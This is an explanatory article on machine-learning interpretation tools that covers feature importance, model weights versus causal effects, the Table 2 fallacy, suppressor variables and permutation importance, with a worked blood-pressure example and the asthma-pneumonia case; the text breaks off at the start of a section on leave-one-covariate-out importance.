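# What interpretation tools return: feature summary statistics, feature plots and displays of model internals

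## What kinds of result do interpretation tools return?

An interpretation tool is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model and returns something about it that a person can read, such as a score, a plot or a picture of its parts. The model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. It takes the values of several features, or input variables (such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel), and predicts the target, the real-world quantity its makers want to know. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field's roots to the regression models of the early nineteenth century, which were small enough to read directly. Many modern models are too large for that, and the paper dates the boom in tools for interpreting them to around 2015.

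In an invented example, a model predicts the severity of a patient's disease from salt intake, blood pressure and drug dose. One tool returns a ranking of these features, with dose first, blood pressure second and salt last. Another returns a curve showing that the average prediction rises with blood pressure. A third returns the weights by which the model multiplies its features, which are 0 for salt, 1 for blood pressure and 0.5 for dose. All three results describe the model correctly. But a doctor who used the ranking or the weights to decide what to change in a patient would go wrong, because in this example salt makes the disease worse and the dose has no effect on its severity. Whether a result supports a claim about causes depends on how the tool computed it and on facts about the world that neither the tool nor the model contains.

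### Five kinds of result

Christoph Molnar, the first of the three authors, also wrote an online textbook with the same title. In *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an earlier edition, he sorts methods into five kinds by what they return.

A feature summary statistic consists of one or more numbers for each feature. An importance score is a single number for each feature, which can be used to rank the features. Other statistics give a number for each pair of features, such as the strength of their interaction (how much the effect of one depends on the value of the other).

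A feature summary visualisation shows a feature's role in a plot. Most statistics can go in either a table or a chart, but some summaries make sense only when drawn. Molnar's example is the partial dependence plot, a curve of the average prediction at each value of one feature, which would be nearly useless as a list of coordinates. Heatmaps, which colour the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text by their part in a prediction, are in this category for the same reason.

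Model internals are parts of the model itself, displayed as the explanation. They include the weights of a linear model and the features and thresholds a decision tree uses to split its cases. They also include the feature detectors inside a convolutional neural network (a type of network common in image recognition), which researchers visualize by finding or generating images that activate them.

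Some methods return data points. A counterfactual explanation is a case close to the one in question, with a few features changed so that the prediction changes in a relevant way. For a patient with blood pressure 1 and dose 2, the model above predicts a severity of 2; a counterfactual method aiming for 1.5 could return the same patient with dose 1. A prototype is a typical case of a predicted class. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides methods that analyse a finished model mainly into example-based and feature-based methods. Data points help only if people can take them in at a glance, which Molnar notes works for images and texts but less well for tables with hundreds of features. Other methods return an interpretable stand-in model, or surrogate. The analyst trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to copy the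 complicated model's predictions over the whole dataset or near a single case. People then read the stand-in through its own weights, splits or feature summaries, so the first three kinds of result cover most of what matters about it. The only new question is how faithful the copy is.

The kinds overlap. The weight of a feature in a linear model is both an internal, because it is part of the model, and a statistic, because it summarises the feature. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023), which applies Molnar's kinds to 24 studies, puts the rules that come out of decision trees among feature summaries in one passage and among model internals in another. Its count has feature summary statistics as the most common result, then internals, then visualisations, but this order means little when the kinds overlap. Its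 introduction instead gives internals as the usual form.

### Sorting by method

The third edition of Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, published in March 2025, adds an introductory chapter, *Methods Overview*, which sorts interpretation tools by how they work instead of by what they return. The chapter's terms are standard in the field.

The first division is between interpretability by design and post hoc interpretation. A model is interpretable by design if its training algorithm can produce only readable models, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree. Post hoc methods analyse a model after training, and they work on readable models too.

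Post hoc methods are model-specific or model-agnostic. A model-specific method uses the inner structure of one type of model, for example to find the images that a neural network's neuron responds to most. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. *Methods Overview* describes the common procedure in four steps: sampling the data, altering the sample, getting the model's predictions for the altered rows, and aggregating them. Permutation feature importance follows this procedure. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows, runs the model on the shuffled table, and records how much its error has grown.

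Model-agnostic methods are local if they explain a single prediction and global if they describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The chapter divides global methods into feature effects, which show how the prediction changes with a feature, and feature importance, which ranks features by how much they matter. The definition of importance varies by method.

These categories also overlap. If an analyst multiplies each weight of a linear model by the patient's value for that feature and subtracts the average of that product over the data, the results are Shapley values, which most people class as a model-agnostic method. The older sorting is still more useful to someone reading a finished analysis, since they have to interpret the ranking or the plot.

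### The model, the data and the world

Whatever its form, a result can be about the model, about the associations in the data, or about the causes in the world. The word "importance" covers all of these. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, report three notions of it that the statisticians Tao Jiang and Art Owen had told apart:

- **Impact on the function.** Take the fitted function at face value and find which feature moves its output most. In a linear model the weight measures this, once the analyst has put the features on comparable scales.
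- **Contribution to accuracy.** Find how much predictive accuracy owes to the feature, for instance by shuffling its values and recording the loss.
- **Causality.** Intervene on the feature, with the other variables fixed, and find how much the target itself changes.

Zhao and Hastie add that only the causal notion concerns science, while the other two concern prediction. Impact on the function is a fact about the model alone. Contribution to accuracy depends on both the model and the data, since computing it requires the real outcomes, but it reflects only the associations that the model uses. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, call the three "distinct issues" and study impact on the prediction, because an algorithm may rely heavily on a feature that experts know has no causal effect, and a good tool should reveal this by giving that feature a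 high score. Such a score is correct, and would mislead only a reader who took it to describe the world rather than the model.

A tool that describes only the model and one that also draws on the data can assign different importance to a feature the model does not use. Mase and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Race is not among its inputs, so any tool that describes the formula alone must give race an importance of zero. Their method starts from the predictions for all defendants, narrows the group to those who resemble one person in a given respect, and records how the average prediction changes. Race can receive some importance under this method because it is associated with features that the score does use. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that assigning importance to unused variables is controversial. *Variable importance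 and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) says that the method can detect redlining (the use of a proxy, such as an address, to disadvantage a group) but can also raise false alarms. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines the choice between describing the model and describing the data for a widely used family of attribution methods, and concludes that neither is right in general and that the choice must depend on the purpose of the analysis.

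Associations also differ from causes. Zhao and Hastie retell a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained models to predict death among pneumonia patients. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The association was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics by withholding that care.

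The effect on the prediction is the change in the model's output when someone changes the value fed into the model, whereas the effect on the outcome is the change in the target when someone changes the feature in the world. As Mase and colleagues point out, the model is on the analyst's computer, so anyone can find an effect on the prediction by running it twice. Finding an effect on the outcome takes real-world data, plus assumptions or an experiment.

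The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a feature's effect on a prediction with its effect on the actual outcome. *Methods Overview* uses "intervention" for the step in which the analyst alters the data, but this changes only the values in a table, not a patient's actual blood pressure. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use "model intervention effect" for the change in a prediction when a feature goes from its current value to a baseline. They describe this quantity as inherently associational, and then look for the conditions under which it does indicate a direct cause of the outcome.

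Measuring a feature's effect on a prediction involves more choices than running a function twice suggests. Owen lists them: which value to start from, which value to change it to, what the other features do in the meantime, and how to combine all the changes into one result. Tools that make these choices differently return different numbers for the same model, even when none of them is in error. Owen also distinguishes the effects of a cause (whether a drug raises the chance of diabetes) from the causes of an effect (whether one patient got diabetes because of the drug). For a model, questions of the first kind have exact answers. But if a bank's model turns down an applicant and a change in any one of five features would have reversed the decision, no computation can settle which of the five was the reason. Dividing the credit among them requires a convention, and Mase and colleagues see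 no way to prove one convention right by comparing them on data.

Researchers do confuse these things in print. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes published applied papers that claim, for example, that a feature "caused" a prediction or that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. It finds that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong additional assumptions about how the data arose. Some recent tools are designed to analyze causal effects. *CAS* (2026) divides up an intervention effect that the analyst has already identified by other means, and it ranks features differently from the usual attribution methods on the same data. *FADO* (2026) trains a model to estimate the effect of intervening on each feature from a table of data. It aims to give a score of zero to non-causal features, such as the drug dose in the opening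 example.

### The blood-pressure example

That example can be made exact. It is invented, and nothing in it is evidence about salt, blood pressure or any drug. Let S, U, E and V be independent standard normal variables: each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and none carries information about the others. S is salt intake. The rest stand for things that nobody recorded, namely other influences on blood pressure (U), other influences on the disease (E) and variation in how doctors prescribe (V). Three equations then produce the remaining variables:

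- blood pressure: B = 0.8S + 0.6U
- disease severity at diagnosis, the target: Y = 2B + E
- drug dose, which a doctor prescribes afterwards: D = Y + V

The equations are structural in Zhao and Hastie's sense, meaning that the right-hand side lists the causes of the left-hand side. A researcher with old records that lack the severity might want to estimate it from S, B and D.

The best predictor of the severity Y is f = B + 0.5D. Salt adds no information once B is known, because S affects Y only through B. The quantity 2B estimates the severity with error E, and the dose D estimates it with error V. Both errors have variance 1, so the best predictor weights the two estimates equally, and their average is B + 0.5D. Its error is Y − f = 0.5E − 0.5V, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This error is uncorrelated with S, B and D. Since all the variables are jointly normal, it is also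 independent of them, so no function of the three features has a lower mean squared error.

The true effects are those of an intervention in the causal sense, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and lets everything downstream change in response. Raising S by one raises B by 0.8, which raises Y by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Raising B by one raises Y by 2. Raising D by one does not change Y, because D does not occur in the equation for Y; a doctor who prescribes more today cannot change how ill the patient was at diagnosis. Zhao and Hastie give a similar example in which a teacher estimates from students' grades how many hours they studied. The estimate may be good, but raising a student's grade would not change how long the student studied.

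| Feature | Weight in the model f | Correlation with Y in the data | True effect on Y of raising it by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt intake S | 0 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| Blood pressure B | 1 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Drug dose D | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 |

The columns show whether a feature matters in the model, in the data and in the world, and no two columns match. The dose has the highest correlation with severity but no effect on it, while salt has a large effect on severity even though it has no weight in the model.

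Blood pressure is a mediator here, a variable through which a feature affects the target, so "the effect of salt" has two meanings. The total effect, 1.6, includes the effect salt has by changing blood pressure. The direct effect, with blood pressure held fixed, is zero. The causal notion of importance in the list above holds the other variables fixed, so it refers to the direct effect, while the true effects in the table are total effects.

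A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the target that affects the target other than through the feature. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's weather from wet ground. Today's weather wets the ground and also affects tomorrow's weather, so wet ground helps predict tomorrow's weather, but wetting the ground with a hose would not change it.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, so the arrows point from them to it. Holding it fixed makes the two variables look related even if they are not. Blood pressure is a collider for S and U. The two are unrelated across all patients, but among patients with the same blood pressure, those who eat more salt must have a lower U, since 0.8S + 0.6U must be the same for all of them.

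The weights in the blood-pressure example differ from the effects even though the example contains no confounder. Salt has zero weight because f includes the mediator. The dose has a weight because it is an effect of the target, and Zhao and Hastie name conditioning on such an effect, along with unmeasured confounding, as a cause of spurious association. They also give a condition, the back-door criterion, under which a partial dependence plot shows the effect on the outcome. Applying it requires knowing which variable causes which, and inspecting f does not reveal this.

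## What can be read from the weights of a simple model?

The weights of f = B + 0.5D show exactly how the model computes every prediction, though they do not reveal causes. Logistic regressions, short decision trees and additive models can be read the same way.

### What the parts mean

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, or coefficient, and adds up the products, usually with a constant. A feature's coefficient is the change in the prediction when that feature goes up by one and the other inputs stay the same. Under f, one more unit of dose always raises the predicted severity by 0.5, whatever the patient's salt intake or blood pressure.

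Logistic regression predicts a probability p, such as a patient's chance of dying. Its weighted sum gives the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the model converts into p. Raising a feature by one adds its coefficient to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power of the coefficient, a factor called the odds ratio. The same odds ratio can mean very different changes in probability. A coefficient of 1 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. According to the conversion table in Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, adding 1 to the log odds raises one patient's risk from 4.7% to 11.9% and another's from 26.9% to 50%. Even specialists can misjudge these numbers. Caruana and colleagues write that six features which add more than 1.5 to a patient's log odds triple the odds, but adding 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

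A decision tree sorts cases by thresholds. At each step the training algorithm picks the feature and threshold that most reduce the error, and each final group, or leaf, predicts the average target of its training cases. In the blood-pressure example, a model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 5. One split at the average value reduces this to 2.35 for dose, 2.45 for blood pressure and 3.37 for salt. The algorithm therefore splits on dose, predicting a severity of 1.63 for patients with an above-average dose and −1.63 for the others (all the variables have mean 0). This describes the tree correctly, but a reader who took the top split for the main cause would be wrong, because dose is the only feature that has no effect on severity. The errors for dose and blood pressure are also so close that, in a modest sample, chance could put blood pressure at the top instead.

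A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, called a shape function. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews these models, whose curves may be smooth splines, combinations of small trees or neural networks. To get a prediction, the reader finds the height of each curve at the feature's value, then adds up the heights and a constant. If the model predicts a probability, the heights are usually in log odds. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those of 85 and over, a difference of 0.6, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which the analyst can draw as heatmaps.

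The heights of the curves depend partly on convention. If an analyst adds 1 to one curve and subtracts 1 from another, every prediction stays the same. Caruana and colleagues therefore shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. Shifting does not help when features are correlated. Zhang and colleagues show that part of one curve can then move into another with little change in the predictions, so equally accurate models can have different curves.

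### Units and rankings

A coefficient is a change per unit, so its size depends on the unit. If the hospital recorded the dose in units ten times as large, the dose's weight in f would be 5 instead of 0.5 and would exceed the weight of blood pressure, but every prediction would stay the same.

The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature. Salt and blood pressure have a standard deviation of 1, and the dose has a variance of 6, so its standard deviation is about 2.45. The standardised weights are therefore 0 for salt, 1 for blood pressure and 1.22 for dose, which now ranks first. A standardised weight measures how much the model's output changes with a typical difference between patients, rather than with a change of one unit, so it depends on the group of patients. In a clinic that gave almost everyone the same dose, with a standard deviation of 0.5,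 the standardised weight of the dose would be 0.25 for the same model.

If a model multiplies features together, the zero point of a feature's scale also affects what the coefficients mean. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, discuss a logistic model of stroke that includes products of HIV status and age and of HIV status and smoking. The coefficient of HIV alone applies only to people whose age and smoking are both coded as zero. They subtract 40 from everyone's age so that this coefficient describes 40-year-old nonsmokers rather than newborns. They also measure age in decades and smoking in packs per day. With years and single cigarettes, the coefficients of the products could look tiny even if the effect of HIV varied a great deal.

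### Why the weights differ from the effects

The true effects in the blood-pressure example are 1.6 for salt, 2 for blood pressure and 0 for dose. The analyst can see why the weights do not match these effects by adding the features to the model one at a time. For each set of features, the table gives the weights that minimise the error.

| Features in the model | Weight of S | Weight of B | Weight of D | Mean squared error |
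|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1.6 | – | – | 2.44 |
| Salt, blood pressure | 0 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Salt, blood pressure, dose | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If salt is the only feature in the model, its weight equals its total effect. Adding blood pressure, the mediator, reduces the weight of salt to its direct effect, which is zero. That zero would mislead a doctor who wants to know whether a patient should eat less salt.

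The weight of blood pressure equals its true effect until the dose is added to the model. The dose depends on the target: D = 2B + E + V. Suppose two patients are on the same dose and one has a blood pressure higher by 1. That patient's 2B is higher by 2, so E + V must be lower by 2. Since E and V have the same variance, each makes up half of this difference on average, and E is lower by 1. The severity, 2B + E, is therefore higher by only 2 − 1 = 1, so the weight of blood pressure is 1, half its true effect.

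The weight of the dose comes from the same equation. If two patients have the same blood pressure and one gets a dose that is higher by 1, E + V is also higher by 1 for that patient, and on average half of this difference comes from E. The weight of 0.5 is this difference in severity, not an effect of the dose, because the dose is a consequence of severity.

The model with all three features has the lowest error, but its weights are furthest from the true effects. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the weights are causal, and a training algorithm that minimises error will use the dose whenever the records contain it.

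### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists call a version of this problem the "Table 2 fallacy", Westreich and Greenland's name for the mistake of reading all the coefficients or odds ratios in one regression as the same kind of effect. The name comes from the layout of many medical papers, where the first table describes the patients and the second lists these numbers for every variable. In the model with salt and blood pressure, the weight of 2 is the total effect of blood pressure, but the weight of 0 is only the direct effect of salt. A table of the two weights would not show this difference.

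Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They assume that age and smoking affect both HIV infection and stroke, and that age also affects smoking. The researcher puts HIV, age and smoking into a logistic regression to remove the confounding of HIV's effect. If these assumptions hold, the coefficient of HIV is its total effect on the log odds of stroke. The coefficient of smoking leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and the coefficient of age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

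Suppose also that an unmeasured variable affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient of HIV is still correct, because holding smoking fixed blocks the only route from the unmeasured variable to HIV. But the coefficient of smoking is now confounded. The coefficient of age is confounded too, because smoking is a common effect of age and the unmeasured variable, so holding smoking fixed makes the two look related. The estimate for HIV therefore requires an adjustment that biases the estimate for age. More generally, a regression can be well designed for one coefficient and give misleading values for the others.

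Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect the study set out to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each variable. If there were no unmeasured variables, a model with age but without HIV would give the total effect of smoking, and a model with age alone would give that of age. They add that wanting a tidy table can lead researchers to use models too simple to fit the data. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which works through the problem on 2,963,888 births in California, describes reporting several effects from one model as still common. A data scientist who ranks all the weights of a predictive model has less basis than these researchers for reading them as effects, because nobody chose the features to make any of the weights causal.

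### Weights on variables that cancel noise

A simulation in Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, shows how little the size of a weight reveals about causes. They generated data from a known causal structure in which every relationship was linear, with coefficient 1 and noise of variance 1, and fitted a linear model to five features:

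ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

The model explained 94.3% of the variance of the target, but x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause the target. The five weights are almost equal in size, so no cut-off would separate the causes from the other features.

Molnar and colleagues explain that a predictive model may use effects of the target and also other causes of those effects. In one structure that fits their description, x₁ causes x₂, both cause Y, Y causes x₄ and x₅, and x₃ is another cause of x₄. The model then has three estimates of Y with equally large errors: x₁ + x₂, x₄ − x₃ and x₅. Averaging them gives x₃ a weight of −1/3 and every other feature a weight of 1/3, with an R² of 0.944. The model subtracts x₃, which has no connection with Y, because it is noise in x₄.

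Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization (2024)* defines it as one that has no statistical association with the target but is associated with a feature that has one. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure differs with age. A model may then use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, which gives age a weight even though age alone carries no information about the disease.

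Brain researchers train classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, and often take a large weight as a sign that the location is involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that this inference can be wrong. In the simplest counterexample, one channel records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second channel records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best way to recover the signal is x₁ − x₂, which gives the two channels equally large weights even though the second contains none of the signal.

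A noise channel can even get a larger weight than a channel that carries the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the classifier should detect, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which is only sampling noise. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

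Their remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the model's output is present in each channel. For a model with one output, the pattern is the covariance of each feature with the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the heartbeat example, this correctly gives 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second.

The conversion solves the problem of suppressors but does not turn weights into causal effects. For the blood-pressure model, the covariances with f are 1.6 for salt, 2 for blood pressure and 5 for dose, and dividing them by the variance of f (4.5) gives 0.36, 0.44 and 1.11. The pattern shows salt again, but the dose, which has no effect on severity, gets the highest value. This is not a defect in the setting of Haufe and colleagues, where a brain process produces the recordings and the researcher wants to know which channels show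 it. In medicine, the question is more often which features produce the disease.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, treat suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon. In the heartbeat example, x₁ is a common effect of the signal and the disturbance, so for a fixed x₁, a larger disturbance implies a smaller signal. They also point out that methods that examine each feature separately, such as the activation pattern, miss information that exists only in combinations of features. For example, if the target is the product of two fair coin flips, each scored as 1 or −1, neither flip alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it.

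*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables (2021)* concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This is right for the question brain researchers were asking, but too strong for the question of how the model computes, which the weights 1 and −1 answer completely. Using a more complicated model does not avoid the problem, because suppressors also affect the common methods for explaining non-linear models, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models (2025)* notes.

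### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia case shows that a readable model can be useful even when its weights are not causal. In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. It learned this rule because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care.

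Caruana and colleagues report that the project's researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma feature. The researchers rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose a logistic regression model instead. It had also learned a negative weight for asthma, but people could see and change that weight.

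Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died, and has 46 features from their histories, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Logistic regression reached 0.843, random forests 0.846, boosted trees 0.849, an additive model 0.854 and an additive model with ten pairs of features 0.858. The differences are small, but on these data the additive models, which are readable, were no less accurate than the random forests and boosted trees.

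In the additive model with pairs, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe fixing this by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term does not change the average risk score over the training data, because each term averages zero there. Asthmatics then get the same score as otherwise identical patients without asthma, which is still too low if asthmatics are in more danger without intensive care. How far to raise the term is a medical judgment, because the records mostly cover asthmatics who received that care.

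The display also showed patterns that the project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana explained in the abstract of a 2017 talk, *AAAS's Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old rule-based system had learned no rule about chest pain, so nobody had thought to look for a problem there. He believes the neural networks had learned the pattern anyway.

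The weights can show a strange term without showing what caused it. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so no analysis of the model or the dataset could have traced the asthma term to it. Explaining the term required knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics. For chest pain, Caruana and colleagues had only a suspicion and called for further investigation. They were also unsure why the age curve jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump may occur because retirement changes people's activity and insurance. At 86, doctors may treat patients differently, or the model may have fitted noise. They warn that people may be tempted to interpret readable models causally, and that adding or removing features and retraining the model would change the curves.

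The negative asthma term may reflect a real causal effect. If intensive care saved these patients, it mediated between asthma and survival, and asthma did lower the risk of death as long as hospitals kept to their policy. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose any problem, because the pattern makes the predictions more accurate. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care hospitals already give, whereas a hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit would change that care.

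## What does one importance number per feature measure?

A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, so it has no short list of weights to read. To find out which features such a model depends on, analysts usually compute an importance score for each feature. Most of these scores compare the error with and without the feature's information. The analyst can remove that information by shuffling the feature's values, redrawing them, or training a new model without them, and this choice changes what the score measures.

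### Shuffling a feature

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance, the growth in a model's error after shuffling one feature, for random forests. The analyst preferably measures it on cases that the model did not see in training, and averages over several shuffles to reduce the influence of chance. As a formula:

importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

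L is the error measure, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction. X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature, X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, and E is the average over cases.

In a linear model, shuffling a feature replaces a patient's value x with another patient's value x′ and changes the prediction by w(x′ − x), where w is the feature's weight. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the average squared change is 2 × w² × the feature's variance. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the squared error grows by exactly this amount for a linear model fitted by least squares. For f = B + 0.5D, the scores are 0 for salt, 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for blood pressure and 2 × 0.25 × 6 = 3 for the dose.

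Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, and call the ratio model reliance. The error of f is 0.5, so its reliance is 1 for salt (no reliance), 5 for blood pressure and 7 for the dose. They suggest using such scores to find the features that people must measure precisely. A hospital that used f would indeed suffer more from scrambled dose records than from scrambled blood pressures, even though the dose has no effect on the disease.

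A feature's permutation score also includes its interactions with other features. If a model correctly predicts the product of the two coin flips in the earlier example, shuffling either coin raises the squared error from 0 to 2. Both coins therefore get a score of 2, although neither is informative by itself. The same interaction counts towards both scores, so the features' scores need not add up to anything meaningful.

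Permutation importance is based on the model's error, which makes it differ from scores based only on predictions. Molnar and colleagues demonstrated this with pure noise, drawing 20 features and a target independently from uniform distributions. They trained a model with xgboost, a program that builds boosted trees, using its default settings. The best possible prediction was the average of the target, but the model overfitted, learning chance patterns in the small training set. On test data, the permutation importance of every feature was about zero. Mean SHAP importance, the average size of the contribution that SHAP assigns to a feature in each prediction, was clearly above zero for a number of features.

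Both results were right. SHAP showed that the model used those features. Using them did not help it predict new cases, so shuffling them did not reduce its accuracy. The zeros would mislead an auditor who wants to know what drives a model's decisions, and the SHAP scores would mislead a scientist looking for features related to the target. Permutation importance computed on the training data would also mislead the scientist, because an overfitted model is more accurate on that data when it uses the noise.

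### Adding up the splits of a tree

Tree-based models offer a cheaper score, impurity importance. Impurity measures how mixed the targets in a group of cases are. In regression it is their variance. In classification it is often the Gini index, the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group belong to different classes. Every split reduces impurity, and the score adds up the reductions from all the splits on a feature:

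importance of feature j = sum, over the splits on j, of (share of cases in the group) × (impurity before the split − average impurity after it)

The average after the split weights the two new groups by their size, and a forest averages the sums over its trees. The score measures how much a feature helped the algorithm fit its training data. It needs no test data or further predictions, because the algorithm already computes the reductions to choose its splits.

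In the one-split tree for the blood-pressure example, the dose gets a score of 5 − 2.35 = 2.65 and the other features get 0. In a random forest, as *ShadowVIMP* describes, each split may use only a random subset of the features. If that subset contains one feature, the first splits give average scores of 0.88 to the dose, 0.85 to blood pressure and 0.54 to salt. This training setting changes the scores a great deal, even though the patients and the disease are the same.

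Impurity importance also increases when a tree memorises noise. If a tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains one patient, it reduces the variance in its training data from 5 to 0, and the features' importances add up to 5. But the three features can explain at most 4.5 of that variance in new patients, so the other 0.5 of importance comes from fitting noise.

Features with many possible splits get more of this undeserved credit. A feature with two categories allows only one split, while a feature with ten unordered categories allows 511, and the best of 511 useless splits will usually look better than a single useless one. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, concluded that a forest's importance scores are unreliable when features differ in their scale of measurement or number of categories, as they often do in genomics.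 Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe a correction that removes the bias and takes barely more time to compute than the ordinary score.

Sources disagree on whether permutation importance has the same defect. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* calls it free of this bias, whereas Hooker and Mentch cite the 2007 paper as evidence that permutation scores in standard forests also favour features with many categories. Both can be partly right. If a forest often splits on a useless feature, shuffling that feature changes many predictions. On held-out data the changes should cancel on average, but they make the score vary more, so the feature is more likely to rank high by chance.

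### Patients who do not exist

Shuffling one column breaks the feature's connection with the target and with the other features. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the blood-pressure example, a patient with a blood pressure of 1.5 usually gets a dose of about 3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Shuffling can give this patient a dose of −3, which the hospital would almost never record. The linear model f applies the same formula to such a patient as to any other. A flexible model has to extrapolate, and its predictions there depend on quirks of the algorithm.

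Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on data whose target was a known weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had weight 1, and the others had weights 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 2,000 cases and independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. The researchers then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear models still produced the correct ranking, but the forests and neural networks placed the two correlated features above the other three with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2.

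A smaller experiment showed how this happens in a forest. The target was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no influence on it. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so the training cases lay along a diagonal and left two corners empty. Where there were data, the forest's predictions correctly depended on x₁ alone. In an empty corner, a tree can only reuse the average of a group of training cases, which may come from either end of the diagonal, so the forest's predictions there also varied with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moved many cases into those corners, which made x₂ appear important. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely from one training run to the next.

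Extrapolation is one of several reasons why correlated features score high. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) identify two mechanisms. The trees tend to select correlated features, and shuffling then gives these features an additional advantage. Whether the high scores are an error depends on the application, according to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. In genetics, a group of correlated markers with high scores may help researchers find the variant that matters. That paper's simulations also showed no bias when none of the features was related to the outcome.

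Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, take the stricter view that methods using unrestricted shuffling are flawed. That seems right for anyone who wants to learn about the data. But unrealistic combinations of feature values are relevant to someone who wants to know how a model would react to faulty inputs, and Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation for that purpose.

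### Retraining and redrawing

One remedy is to leave the feature out and train a new model, a method known as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

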